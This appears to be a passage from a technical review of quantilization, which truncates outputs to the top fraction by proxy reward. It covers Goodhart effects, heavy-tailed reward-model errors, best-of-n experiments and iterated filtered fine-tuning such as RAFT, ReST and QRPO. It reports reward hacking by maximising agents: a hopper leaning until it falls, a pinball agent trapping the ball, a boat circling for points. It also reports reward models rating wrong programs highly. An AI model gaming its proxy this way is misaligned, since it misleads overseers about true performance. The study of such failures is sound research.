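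Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know in advance which regime they are in, because nobody can write down the true reward of a general-purpose system, so the tail of the error is unknown. They regard the harmful regime as a plausible default and call for a principled limit on optimisation. They are right about the extreme tail, since Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that measuring a best-of-n curve up to some n can't rule out a decline at larger n. But a developer who fixes q doesn't need to know the extreme tail, because the average true reward over the top fraction can be measured if that reward is bounded and people can judge individual outputs. Fixing q also limits optimisation, although limiting one round of selection gives little assurance about training that continues for many rounds.

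### When bad outputs have the noisiest scores

All of this assumes that the proxy's errors are equally large for good and bad outputs. That is probably untrue of real reward models, since strange outputs are harder to score than ordinary competent ones.

Gui, Shao and colleagues show that a tighter cut can hurt even when the proxy's errors are normal, if the errors' standard deviation σ depends on the true reward. If σ is largest at a true reward of r_σ, the mean true reward of the surviving outputs tends to r_σ as the cut tightens. When r_σ is below the reference model's average, a tight enough cut gives a lower mean true reward than sampling from the model at random.

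When the proxy's error is normal with standard deviation σ, the log-probability that an output with true reward r gets a very high score s is about −s²/(2σ²) + sr/σ². The first term grows with the square of s and depends only on the noise, while the second, which contains r, grows only in proportion to s. An extreme score is therefore better explained by high noise than by high true reward.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The share of correct answers among the survivors is then:

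| Score threshold | Kept fraction q | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 76% |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 70% |
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.004 | 18% |

The best cut keeps about the top third of samples. The usual q = 0.1 still helps, but q = 0.004 does far worse than an ordinary draw from the reference model. This happens without a heavy tail, and even though correct answers score higher on average throughout.

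When losses are unbounded, tightening the cut can make the mean true reward of the kept outputs fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which this happens even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the true reward, so checking only those two quantities would not reveal the problem. It happens because the errors of worse outputs have heavier tails. The density cap still applies at every fixed q, so any particular cut causes only a finite loss.

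### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

Heavy-tailed errors do more damage under a KL penalty than under a cap. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, meaning that very high values are at least exponentially rare, these policies do no better in the limit than the reference policy.

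The construction takes a very high score t and raises the probability of exceeding it to a small number p. All outputs above t become more likely by the same factor, and the rest become slightly less likely. The mean proxy reward rises by at least about p × t. The KL divergence is roughly

p × log( p / P_ref(r̂ > t) ).

For a heavy-tailed proxy, log(1/P_ref(r̂ > t)) grows more slowly than t, so p can shrink fast enough that the divergence approaches zero while p × t still grows.

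Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1. A policy whose proxy reward exceeds 10⁶ once in a thousand outputs gains about 1,500 in mean proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.034. One whose proxy reward exceeds 10¹² once in a million outputs gains about 1.5 million at a divergence of 0.00007. In the second case, 999,999 outputs in a million look like ordinary reference draws, so the mean true reward hardly moves unless the remaining one is extraordinarily good or bad. The exponential tilt doesn't exist for this reference policy because its normaliser is infinite.

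A fixed cap on the density ratio rules these policies out, since the first requires a ratio of 10¹⁵ and the second a ratio of 10³⁰. With a cap of 10, the probability of a score above one million can rise only from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁷. Truncation at q = 0.1 achieves the highest mean proxy reward possible under that cap, which is 3.2. More generally, if the reference policy has a finite mean proxy reward, every capped policy does too.

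The cap doesn't guarantee an improvement in true reward. Kwa and colleagues also analyse selection above a score threshold, which for a single prompt is truncation. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true reward, the mean true reward returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. Continuing to lower q then loosens the cap and eventually loses the gain. Matrenok and colleagues replace raw scores with quantiles before applying a KL penalty, which bounds the proxy reward but leaves the ranking and the curve Q unchanged.

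The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training is likely to find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that optimising proxy reward minus a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence than drive the divergence to zero. They also measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with seven billion. The distribution of Starling's scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but was less clear for random strings of tokens.

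They then searched directly for strings that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against about 0.33 for ordinary text, and its probability under the Llama model was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Returning it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise mean proxy reward by only about 0.02, so doing so would not help a policy under a KL penalty. A stronger search might find strings that Starling overrates more, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

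These measurements don't explain why over-optimisation occurs with reward models of this kind, since the theory predicts steady improvement when errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent, which would make real reward models more like the example with noisy bad answers than any column of the first table.

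### Accuracy among the best outputs

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) argues that developers should concentrate on getting the top of the proxy's ranking right, because errors there do the most damage. The paper studies training with a KL penalty and assumes that the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy only changes the order of the outputs. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the mean true reward is an average of Q(u) with weights proportional to exp(u/β). With β = 0.1, an output at the very top gets 148 times the weight of one at the median.

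One comparison is between a proxy that reverses the order of the best outputs and one that reverses the order of the worst. The first looks acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly but misjudges the rest comes close to the best achievable win rate at a moderate divergence.

Under truncation, if the proxy reverses the order of the top tenth of outputs, the mean true reward falls from 0.95 at q = 0.1 to 0.905 at q = 0.01. Reversing the bottom tenth has no effect on any cut that discards those outputs.

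But the top here means the outputs with the highest scores, which aren't necessarily the best ones. In the running example, the proxy ranks all the ordinary outputs perfectly, yet tight cuts fail because of the exploits. A reward model trained only to distinguish excellent answers from good ones could have the same fault.

The experimental evidence comes from rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric and then refine it by looking for differences between two answers. The answers came from either a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or a better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting scores and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The table gives the trained model's win rates and how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's judgment of which of two answers was better.

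| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, strong answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one better pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four better pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four better, more varied pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

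The second and third rows are the most informative. Using a better pair instead of a good one made the rubric more accurate on strong answers but slightly less accurate on weaker ones, and the trained model improved in both fields. In longer runs, the more refined rubrics also delayed over-optimisation until late in training.

The last two rows fit the claim less well, because training on the more varied pairs produced the better model even though agreement on strong answers was lower. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which removes one source of disagreement but may make the method look better than it is. The health results have some outside support, since scores on HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-written criteria, rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the last one.

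Truncation requires less of the proxy than training against it or taking the best of many draws. At q = 0.1, the proxy only has to separate the top tenth from the rest, and the order within the top tenth doesn't matter. In these experiments, agreement was below half on strong answers (counting ties as errors) and about two thirds on weaker ones. With a rubric like that, a moderate cut can use the distinctions the proxy makes fairly well and leave the choice among the best answers to chance.

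## What experiments have found

Early experiments on quantilization used agents in small simulated worlds. More recent ones use language models and mostly test best-of-n and its softer variants, but their stored answers also show how truncation would have performed.

### A grid with one corrupt tile

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) placed an agent on a grid of 25 tiles. On one corrupt tile the agent observed a reward of 1, but the true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. The agent could move or stay put, and each run lasted a million steps.

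The quantilising agent explored until it had visited every tile. It then picked at random among the tiles with an observed reward of at least δ, went there and stayed. The team compared it with two ordinary learning agents. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a random move one time in ten. Its softmax variant picks actions at random, with a higher probability for those with higher estimates. The table gives the mean true reward over 100 runs. The last column gives the expected reward from choosing evenly among the goal and corrupt tiles.

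| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent observed a reward of about 0.92 in every layout because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent observed about as much, between 0.84 and 0.98, but usually earned far more true reward.

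Here δ is a fixed score threshold, not the fraction kept. All three values of δ lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they admit the same tiles and should give the same result. With two or four goal tiles, the results roughly match the even choice. With one goal tile, 0.133 and 0.049 are much too low to be due to chance. Everitt and colleagues note that the best δ varies with the layout but don't explain why. The cause is probably in the implementation.

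The quantilising agent's results also varied widely between runs. With two goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.42 and 0.45, because the agent chooses one tile and then stays there. About a third of these runs should end on the corrupt tile and earn almost nothing for the rest of the million steps.

Randomising helps more when more good options score as high as the bad one. With one goal tile, an agent that chooses evenly among the top-scoring tiles is 12.5 times as likely to pick the corrupt tile as an agent that chooses from all tiles at random. With four goal tiles, it is only 5 times as likely. Everitt and colleagues expect there to be many good options in a boat-racing game where a trained agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so they suggest that a quantilising agent could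 accept about 20% less observed reward and choose among many ways of winning.

### Imitating the best demonstrations

Carey moved to harder tasks and used recorded human play as the reference. He ranked the recordings by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with an agent trained to maximise the proxy.

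| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Recordings | Kept at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 | about 9 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Distance plus time before falling | 3,835 | about 38 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | about 4 |

The maximisers gamed all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent scored indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers on every task.

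The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation, which only the hopper quantilizer at q = 0.01 clearly beat. Looser cuts brought little improvement on the hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong. The paper's methods section is also inconsistent with its results: it describes values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, while the results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

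Too little data may explain some of this, since at q = 0.01 the pinball network had only about four games to learn from. Tighter cuts didn't reliably raise even the proxy reward in Video Pinball, so that task was a poor test of whether a higher proxy reward brings a higher true reward. Carey had expected quantilization to do best there, because it was the only one of the three tasks where hidden effects can't be positive and a guarantee applies. Quantilization instead did best in the hopper task, where forward lean correlated with good performance in the human recordings.

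The hopper result is also weak evidence about random sampling, because the network predicted a distribution of movements for each joint and the robot made the average movement instead of drawing one. An average of two movements that people made may be one that nobody made, so the cap of 1/q doesn't apply. The experiment is better evidence for copying good demonstrations than for the truncated policy.

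### Best-of-n and the χ² policy

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with their χ² policy, which also discards outputs below a threshold but gives the others more weight the further they exceed it. They generated about 20,000 answers per question from several small language models and repeatedly drew subsets to simulate separate runs. The questions came from GSM8K, the harder MATH problem set, and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They scored the answers with four reward models, including OASST, with which best-of-n declined in the GSM8K study by Schweisthal and colleagues.

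The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single draw, so +100% would mean twice as many correct answers. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws.

| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, χ² policy | +4% | +25% | +57% | +53% |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| MMLU, χ² policy | +1% | +15% | +35% | +25% |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −2% | +13% | +37% | +22% |
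| MATH, χ² policy | +10% | +46% | +130% | +91% |
| MATH, best-of-n | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |

The standard errors are about 2 percentage points for GSM8K and between 7 and 12 for the other tasks, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Across all four language models in the full results, the χ² policy had the higher average in 28 of 44 comparisons and best-of-n in 15, with one tie. With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-n never had the higher average.

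The comparison is biased towards the χ² policy, because the team reported its best setting of β but fixed n at 8,192. When they also tuned n, best-of-n did about as well. The table therefore mostly shows how much it hurts to select too aggressively with a poor proxy. The χ² policy and truncation do share a practical advantage over best-of-n, because extra draws bring the system closer to a fixed target policy instead of making the selection more aggressive.

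Right-or-wrong tasks may also hide differences between the rules. On such a task, the ideal policy is the reference model conditioned on being correct, which raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Limiting the average density ratio is then equivalent to limiting the largest one. Huang and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the small differences and expect larger differences if graders judge whole proofs instead of final answers.

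With the better reward models, extreme selection often remains safe. For one GSM8K question that the team examined closely, ArmoRM scored some correct answers above every wrong one, so a tight enough cut would leave only correct answers.

### Testing every cut on one labelled pool

A pool of stored answers with known true rewards is enough to evaluate truncation at many values of q without new sampling. For each prompt, experimenters can sort K answers by proxy reward and average the true rewards of the top m. The mean of these averages across prompts estimates the truncated policy's true reward at q = m/K. If qK isn't a whole number, the answer at the boundary gets a fractional weight. Answers with tied proxy rewards share their average true reward.

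Suppose a pool has ten answers, ranked from lowest score to highest, and the third, fifth, seventh, eighth and ninth are correct. At q = 0.1, only the top answer is kept, and it is wrong, so accuracy is zero. Accuracy rises to 50% at q = 0.2, 67% at 0.3 and 75% at 0.4, then falls to 60% at 0.5 and 50% with no cut. Averaging over hundreds of prompts gives a smoother curve.

The same pool also gives the best-of-n curve. Gui, Shao and colleagues use the formula

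V_n = Σ r_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where r_j is the true reward of the answer ranked j from the bottom and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that answer j is the best of n answers drawn from the pool without replacement. In the example, best-of-2 has an accuracy of 60%, best-of-5 48%, and best-of-10 zero.

Averaging the top m answers exactly evaluates the batch procedure that draws K answers and shortlists m. It has a small error as an evaluation of π_q itself, because the threshold varies from pool to pool. The pool size also limits how small a q can be tested. A pool of 32 answers per prompt is too small to test q = 0.01, while Huang and colleagues' pools would have about 20 answers in the top thousandth. A developer should choose q on one set of prompts and measure the gain on another, or chance variation will make the chosen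 q look better than it is.

### Where truncation would have failed

Gui, Shao and colleagues provide such an evaluation, although they designed it as an audit of best-of-n. They took public pools of 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models released in 2024, and scored them with 13 reward models on five tasks. For each of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, they calculated the tail excess of the four highest-scoring answers, which is the gain from truncation at q = 1/8.

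Truncation would have lowered accuracy in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The second column shows how often the reward model ranked a correct program above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Truncation at q = 1/8 | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
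| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise and fall as n grew. For the four reward models with a best n of 1, any amount of selection made results worse, and for three of them, truncation at q = 1/8 did nearly as much damage as best-of-32. These reward models ranked programs less accurately than chance. Capping the density ratio limits the harm such a proxy does but cannot make it useful.

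A looser cut helped little. At q = 1/4, five of the six combinations still lost accuracy, and Eurus gained 0.3 points. At q = 1/16, all six lost accuracy, as did one combination on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With about 500 programming problems, the small changes for Eurus could be sampling error.

The average for Eurus also combines two large, opposite effects. The four programs it scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some language models and hurt with others. A developer who changes the reference model should therefore test the cut again, even if the task and the reward model stay the same.

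The high-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse, define the requested function and come with an explanation outside the code. They were less likely to contain examples or tests. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with the concern that a reward model can give incorrect programs high scores because of their presentation.

In a second experiment, the team generated 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and varied the reward model's input. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from truncation at q = 0.01.

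| Input to the reward model | Tulu-3 8B | Skywork Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +5.4 | +8.4 |
| Answer alone | −3.1 | +10.1 |
| Placeholder instead of the question | +4.9 | +8.9 |
| Question from another problem | +2.3 | +0.5 |

When Tulu scored the answer alone, best-of-n peaked at n = 4 and lost 6.0 points by n = 256. The missing question can't fully explain this, because the score worked well when a placeholder replaced the question. The answer-only test also presented the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's, which may have made the reward model's scores less reliable. A seemingly minor formatting choice can therefore determine whether a tight cut helps or hurts.

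The team tested four reward models with the question included, and none showed a statistically clear decline on MATH or GSM8K up to n = 256. In the other two studies, the declines on GSM8K came with OASST, the weakest of Huang and colleagues' four reward models. On school-level maths, selection alone therefore seems to cause over-optimisation mainly when the reward model is a weak proxy.

### Softer selection and a tuned budget

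Another option when the highest-ranked samples are bad is to select less aggressively. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses examples with both proxy and true rewards to find the best setting for best-of-n, soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson. They report that the tuned rules avoid the decline in true reward and outperform standard best-of-n.

Their search relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, but it fails in some cases. Suppose answers are correct if their score quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n accuracy is then 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a correct version, in which the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q, the curve of true reward along the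 ranking. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if Q has a single peak.

They also tested two softer alternatives to best-of-32 on the public pools, tuning both on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half. The soft rule drew from all 32 answers with weights that rise exponentially with score rank. The other method capped n only where the top four answers looked worse than average. On average over the 65 combinations, the soft rule gained 0.7 percentage points over best-of-32, which could be chance, and the cap gained 0.9. In the six failing combinations, both gained about 9 points. Much of this gain comes from nearly abandoning selection, since a single draw was best for four of those reward models.

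Both methods need true rewards for some answers. Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method by Hsu and colleagues, avoids this by estimating how heavy the tail of the proxy scores is and using the estimate to choose between harder and more cautious selection. Gui, Shao and colleagues could not test it on the public pools, which lacked the normalised scores it needs. They did test a simpler statistic, the spread of the highest scores, as a predictor of where a cap on n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.36, against 0.98 for the accuracy of the top four answers and 0.97 for ordinary ranking accuracy. The shape of the scores alone doesn't show whether the high-scoring answers are good.

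### What best-of-n results imply for truncation

Best-of-n is truncation at a random kept fraction, so its mean true reward is an average of the truncated policy's true reward T(q) over different values of q. An average can't exceed the highest value it includes. For any n, therefore, some fixed cut does at least as well:

max over q of T(q) ≥ V_n.

This also holds when both sides are averaged over many prompts with the same q. In Schweisthal and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, best-of-n with Gemma-2-2B and OASST gained at least 4.84 points at its best setting, so some cut would have gained at least as much.

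The argument extends to every rule whose density ratio never falls as the score rises, because such a rule is also a mixture of truncated policies. These rules include Best-of-Poisson and the soft rule based on ranks. The χ² policy uses raw scores, so its mixture varies by prompt, and matching it may require a different q for each prompt.

A developer can know that a good cut exists without knowing which one it is, and a badly chosen q can do worse than a well-chosen n. Developers also can't find the best q by taking 1/n for the best n. In the running example, the best n is 31, but the best cut keeps one output in 22. If the best-of-n curve falls at some point, Q must fall somewhere too, but developers need labelled answers to check whether a particular cut keeps enough good outputs to make up for the bad ones.

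These experiments also don't measure the rare, severe costs that motivated quantilization. They score accuracy, which gives every wrong answer the same weight. The MBPP+ pool contains about 16,000 programs, so it has less than a 2% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure. Pools of this size can help a developer choose q for ordinary errors, but they can't show that the mean hidden cost k is small.

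## Repeated truncation in training and in sequences of decisions

Sampling from the top fraction takes several draws for every answer. A developer can do this extra sampling just once, by training a model on the answers above the cutoff, so that a single draw is enough later. This makes it tempting to truncate again, using the new model as the reference. An agent that acts many times can also truncate at every step. In both cases, the density ratios from each truncation multiply.

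### Fitting a model to the kept outputs

The procedure is to draw outputs from π_ref, discard those below the top fraction q, and train a new model π_θ to give the rest a high probability. The average training loss is

−E_q[log π_θ(y)] = KL(π_q‖π_θ) + H(π_q),

where H(π_q) is the entropy of the truncated policy and doesn't depend on the new model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood therefore reproduces π_q.

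A real model generalises from what the kept outputs have in common. The loss rises when π_θ assigns low probability to kept outputs, but it has no term that penalises a particular output below the threshold or a density ratio above 1/q.

Suppose answers differ only in one trait, such as how confident they sound. Under the reference policy, the trait is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy reward rises with it. Truncating at q = 0.1 keeps only answers above 1.28. If the new model can produce only normal distributions, its best fit to the truncated distribution has mean 1.75 and standard deviation 0.41. About 12.5% of its outputs fall below the threshold, and some are 15.5 times as likely as under the reference policy, above the truncated distribution's cap of 10.

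A developer can restore a cap afterwards, because the probability a language model assigns to any text can be computed. The system draws y from π_θ and accepts it with probability min(1, M × π_ref(y)/π_θ(y)). If it rejects y, it returns a draw from π_ref instead. No output is then more than M + 1 times as likely as under π_ref. This requires running both models, which reduces the saving.

A proponent of risk-averse AI, in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Filtered fine-tuning is an obvious candidate, but it trains a model that resembles a quantilizer on the data, and a quantilizer's guarantee depends on rare outputs that the data hardly cover.

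### Filtering, rising thresholds and reward tokens

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a model on its own best answers. For each prompt in a batch, it draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, then trains the model on the kept answers. The updated model generates answers for the next batch, and the rounds continue until the reward converges. Dong and colleagues call 1/K the acceptance ratio, but each round targets the best-of-K distribution rather than truncation at 1/K.

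The RAFT paper reports gains in reward and other automatic metrics on a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, using a reward model that picked the preferred answer in about 75% of comparisons. RAFT also needs less memory than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that typically keeps four models loaded at once, because it can generate, score and train in turn with one model loaded at a time.

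The ideal solution in *RAFT* is a policy that always returns the highest-scoring answer, and each round moves the model towards it. The method therefore selects answers much as a quantilizer does, but it does not fix the final fraction kept.

ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples a pool of outputs, fine-tunes on those above a threshold, and fine-tunes again at higher thresholds before sampling a new pool. The truncation compounds when the trained model supplies the next pool, but not when the threshold rises within one pool. If the cuts keep the top half, then the top quarter and then the top tenth of the same pool, an exact fit to the last set is π_q at q = 0.1.

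Quark, a method from 2022, keeps the low-scoring outputs too. It sorts samples into bands by reward quantile, puts a token for the band in front of each sample, and trains the model on all of them. To generate, the system supplies the token for the top band. If that band holds a fraction q of the reference samples, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | top band) = π_ref(y) × P(top band | y) / q.

The probability that y is in the top band is 1 if its reward is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, so a model that perfectly learned the distribution of y given the top band would sample from π_q.

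A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes an online version in which the model is conditioned on a reward in the top 5% of those observed so far, and its outputs are then added to the training data. The target rises as better outputs accumulate. If new outputs replaced the old data entirely, the second round would condition on the top 0.25% of the original distribution. Mixing old and new data equally only slows the rise. The original top 5% then makes up 52.5% of the combined data, so its top 5% corresponds to the top 0.48% of the original distribution. Jermyn replies that gradual improvement doesn't reassure him much, because a continuous path could lead from typical human behaviour to a dangerous model.

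Filtered fine-tuning remains in use. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) presents it, with a frozen reward model, as a stable alternative or precursor to reinforcement learning. Because the reward model is frozen, it ranks outputs the same way in every round, so the effect of repeated filtering is easy to calculate.

### How rounds compound

Suppose the first round fits π_q exactly. Every surviving output is 1/q times as likely as before, and the ranking hasn't changed. The top fraction q of the new policy therefore had a probability of q × q under the original one, and conditioning on it gives a density ratio of 1/q². By the same argument, k exact rounds at q equal one cut at qᵏ. For example, two cuts to the top tenth keep the top hundredth. Over k rounds, the bound on hidden costs grows from E_ref[c]/q to E_ref[c]/qᵏ.

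Even a gentle cut becomes extreme when repeated enough times. The table shows the effect of repeatedly keeping the top half in the running example, where exploits have a reference probability of 0.001.

| Rounds at q = 0.5 | Share of original policy kept | Exploits | Mean true reward | KL from previous round | KL from original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
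| 3 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 3.47 |
| 7 | 0.78% | 13% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 4.85 |
| 9 | 0.20% | 51% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 6.24 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 100% | 0 | 0.69 | 6.93 |

A team that compares each model only with its predecessor gets 0.69 every round, even in the round that removes the last good answers.

More generally, the density ratio to the original policy is the product of the ratios for the individual rounds. If each round caps its ratio at M, the total after k rounds can reach Mᵏ, and with exact truncation it does. An average divergence such as KL can even exceed the sum of its values for the individual rounds. Suppose each of a hundred rounds shifts a normal distribution by a tenth of its standard deviation. The KL divergence from the previous round is 0.005 each time, which adds up to 0.5, but the total shift is ten standard deviations, so the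 KL divergence from the original distribution is 50.

Training also makes it practical to use cuts that would require too many draws at inference time. Sampling directly from the top thousandth takes 1,000 draws per answer on average. Three rounds of training at q = 0.1 reach the same cut with about ten draws per training example in each round, and the trained model then needs only one draw per answer. The number of draws needed at inference time had been an unplanned limit on selection, and repeated training removes it.

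Developers can keep the total density ratio within M over k exact rounds by setting q = M^(−1/k). With a total cap of 10 over five rounds, each round can keep the top 63%. This formula is only a guide for fitted models, which can exceed their cap in every round.

Dong and colleagues offer another remedy, an optional penalty that compares the current model π with the initial model π₀. Their system then ranks answers by

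r̂(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

An answer that has already become much more likely drops in rank. If π is the exponential tilt of π₀ with the same β, every answer has the same adjusted score, so further selection favors none of them. A penalty against the previous round's model has no such stopping point, because its reference moves with the policy and the next round can select just as strongly as the last.

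Fitted models can also lose variety before they gain much reward. In the example with the normally distributed trait, two exact cuts at q = 0.1 give a mean of 2.67, but fitting a normal distribution after each cut gives 2.48. Each round of cutting and fitting shrinks the standard deviation to 41% of its previous value, so the mean can never pass 2.98, while exact cuts would keep raising it. After six rounds, the standard deviation is about half a per cent of the original. The proxy reward may therefore stop rising only because the model has few different answers left to choose from. This matters for RAFT, which stops when the reward converges.

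### Quantile rewards over several rounds

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) trains towards the exponential tilt of the score quantiles instead of a cut. Because the normaliser Z is known exactly, Matrenok and colleagues can set a target for each answer separately. For an answer at score quantile u, the target is

log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) = u/β − log Z, with Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1).

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. An answer's probability should rise if u is above β log Z, which for small β is close to 1 − β log(1/β). QRPO therefore reinforces a fraction of about β log(1/β) of the reference samples. At the top of the ranking, where u = 1, the target density ratio is almost exactly 1/β.

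| β | Reference samples reinforced | Largest target ratio | Truncation with the same largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 10 | top 10% |
| 0.01 | 4.6% | 100 | top 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 1,000 | top 0.1% |

Matrenok and colleagues round the second column to 23%, 5% and 1%. So in the ideal case, QRPO at β has the same cap as truncation at q = β, but it reinforces more samples and favours the best of them most.

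The trained model can depart from this target for the same reason as in filtered fine-tuning. When the training answers came from the reference model, their overall probability fell at every β the team tried, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Matching the target requires this drop, since most samples lie below the threshold. In a data set of preferred and rejected answers, the average quantile was 0.91 for the preferred answers and 0.45 for the rejected ones. At β = 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at 0.01 and below, both became less likely.

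The probability that training removes has to go to answers outside the data, and which answers gain it depends on how the model generalises. This often works, and the best chat results came from β = 0.0003, which reinforces only about one reference sample in 400. But the team also saw models improve quickly at small β and then degrade sharply, and they advise against such settings for broad training.

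The table compares QRPO with plain fine-tuning on good answers and with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. All rows start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. LeetCode is a set of programming problems, and AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark whose scores here are corrected for length. Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback are the training data sets.

| Method | LeetCode, tests passed | AlpacaEval 2, Magpie-Air | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback |
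|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct or preferred answers | 18.8% | 23.0% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 47.7% | 39.4% |
| QRPO | 32.7% | 50.6% | 49.8% |

Fine-tuning on good answers alone did worst in every column and twice scored below the starting model. The chat rows are not a fair test of RAFT, because the preferred answers came from existing data sets, and those in UltraFeedback were generally worse than what the starting model could write. With a Mistral model, QRPO led the best alternative by only 0.4 points on Magpie-Air and had no lead on UltraFeedback.

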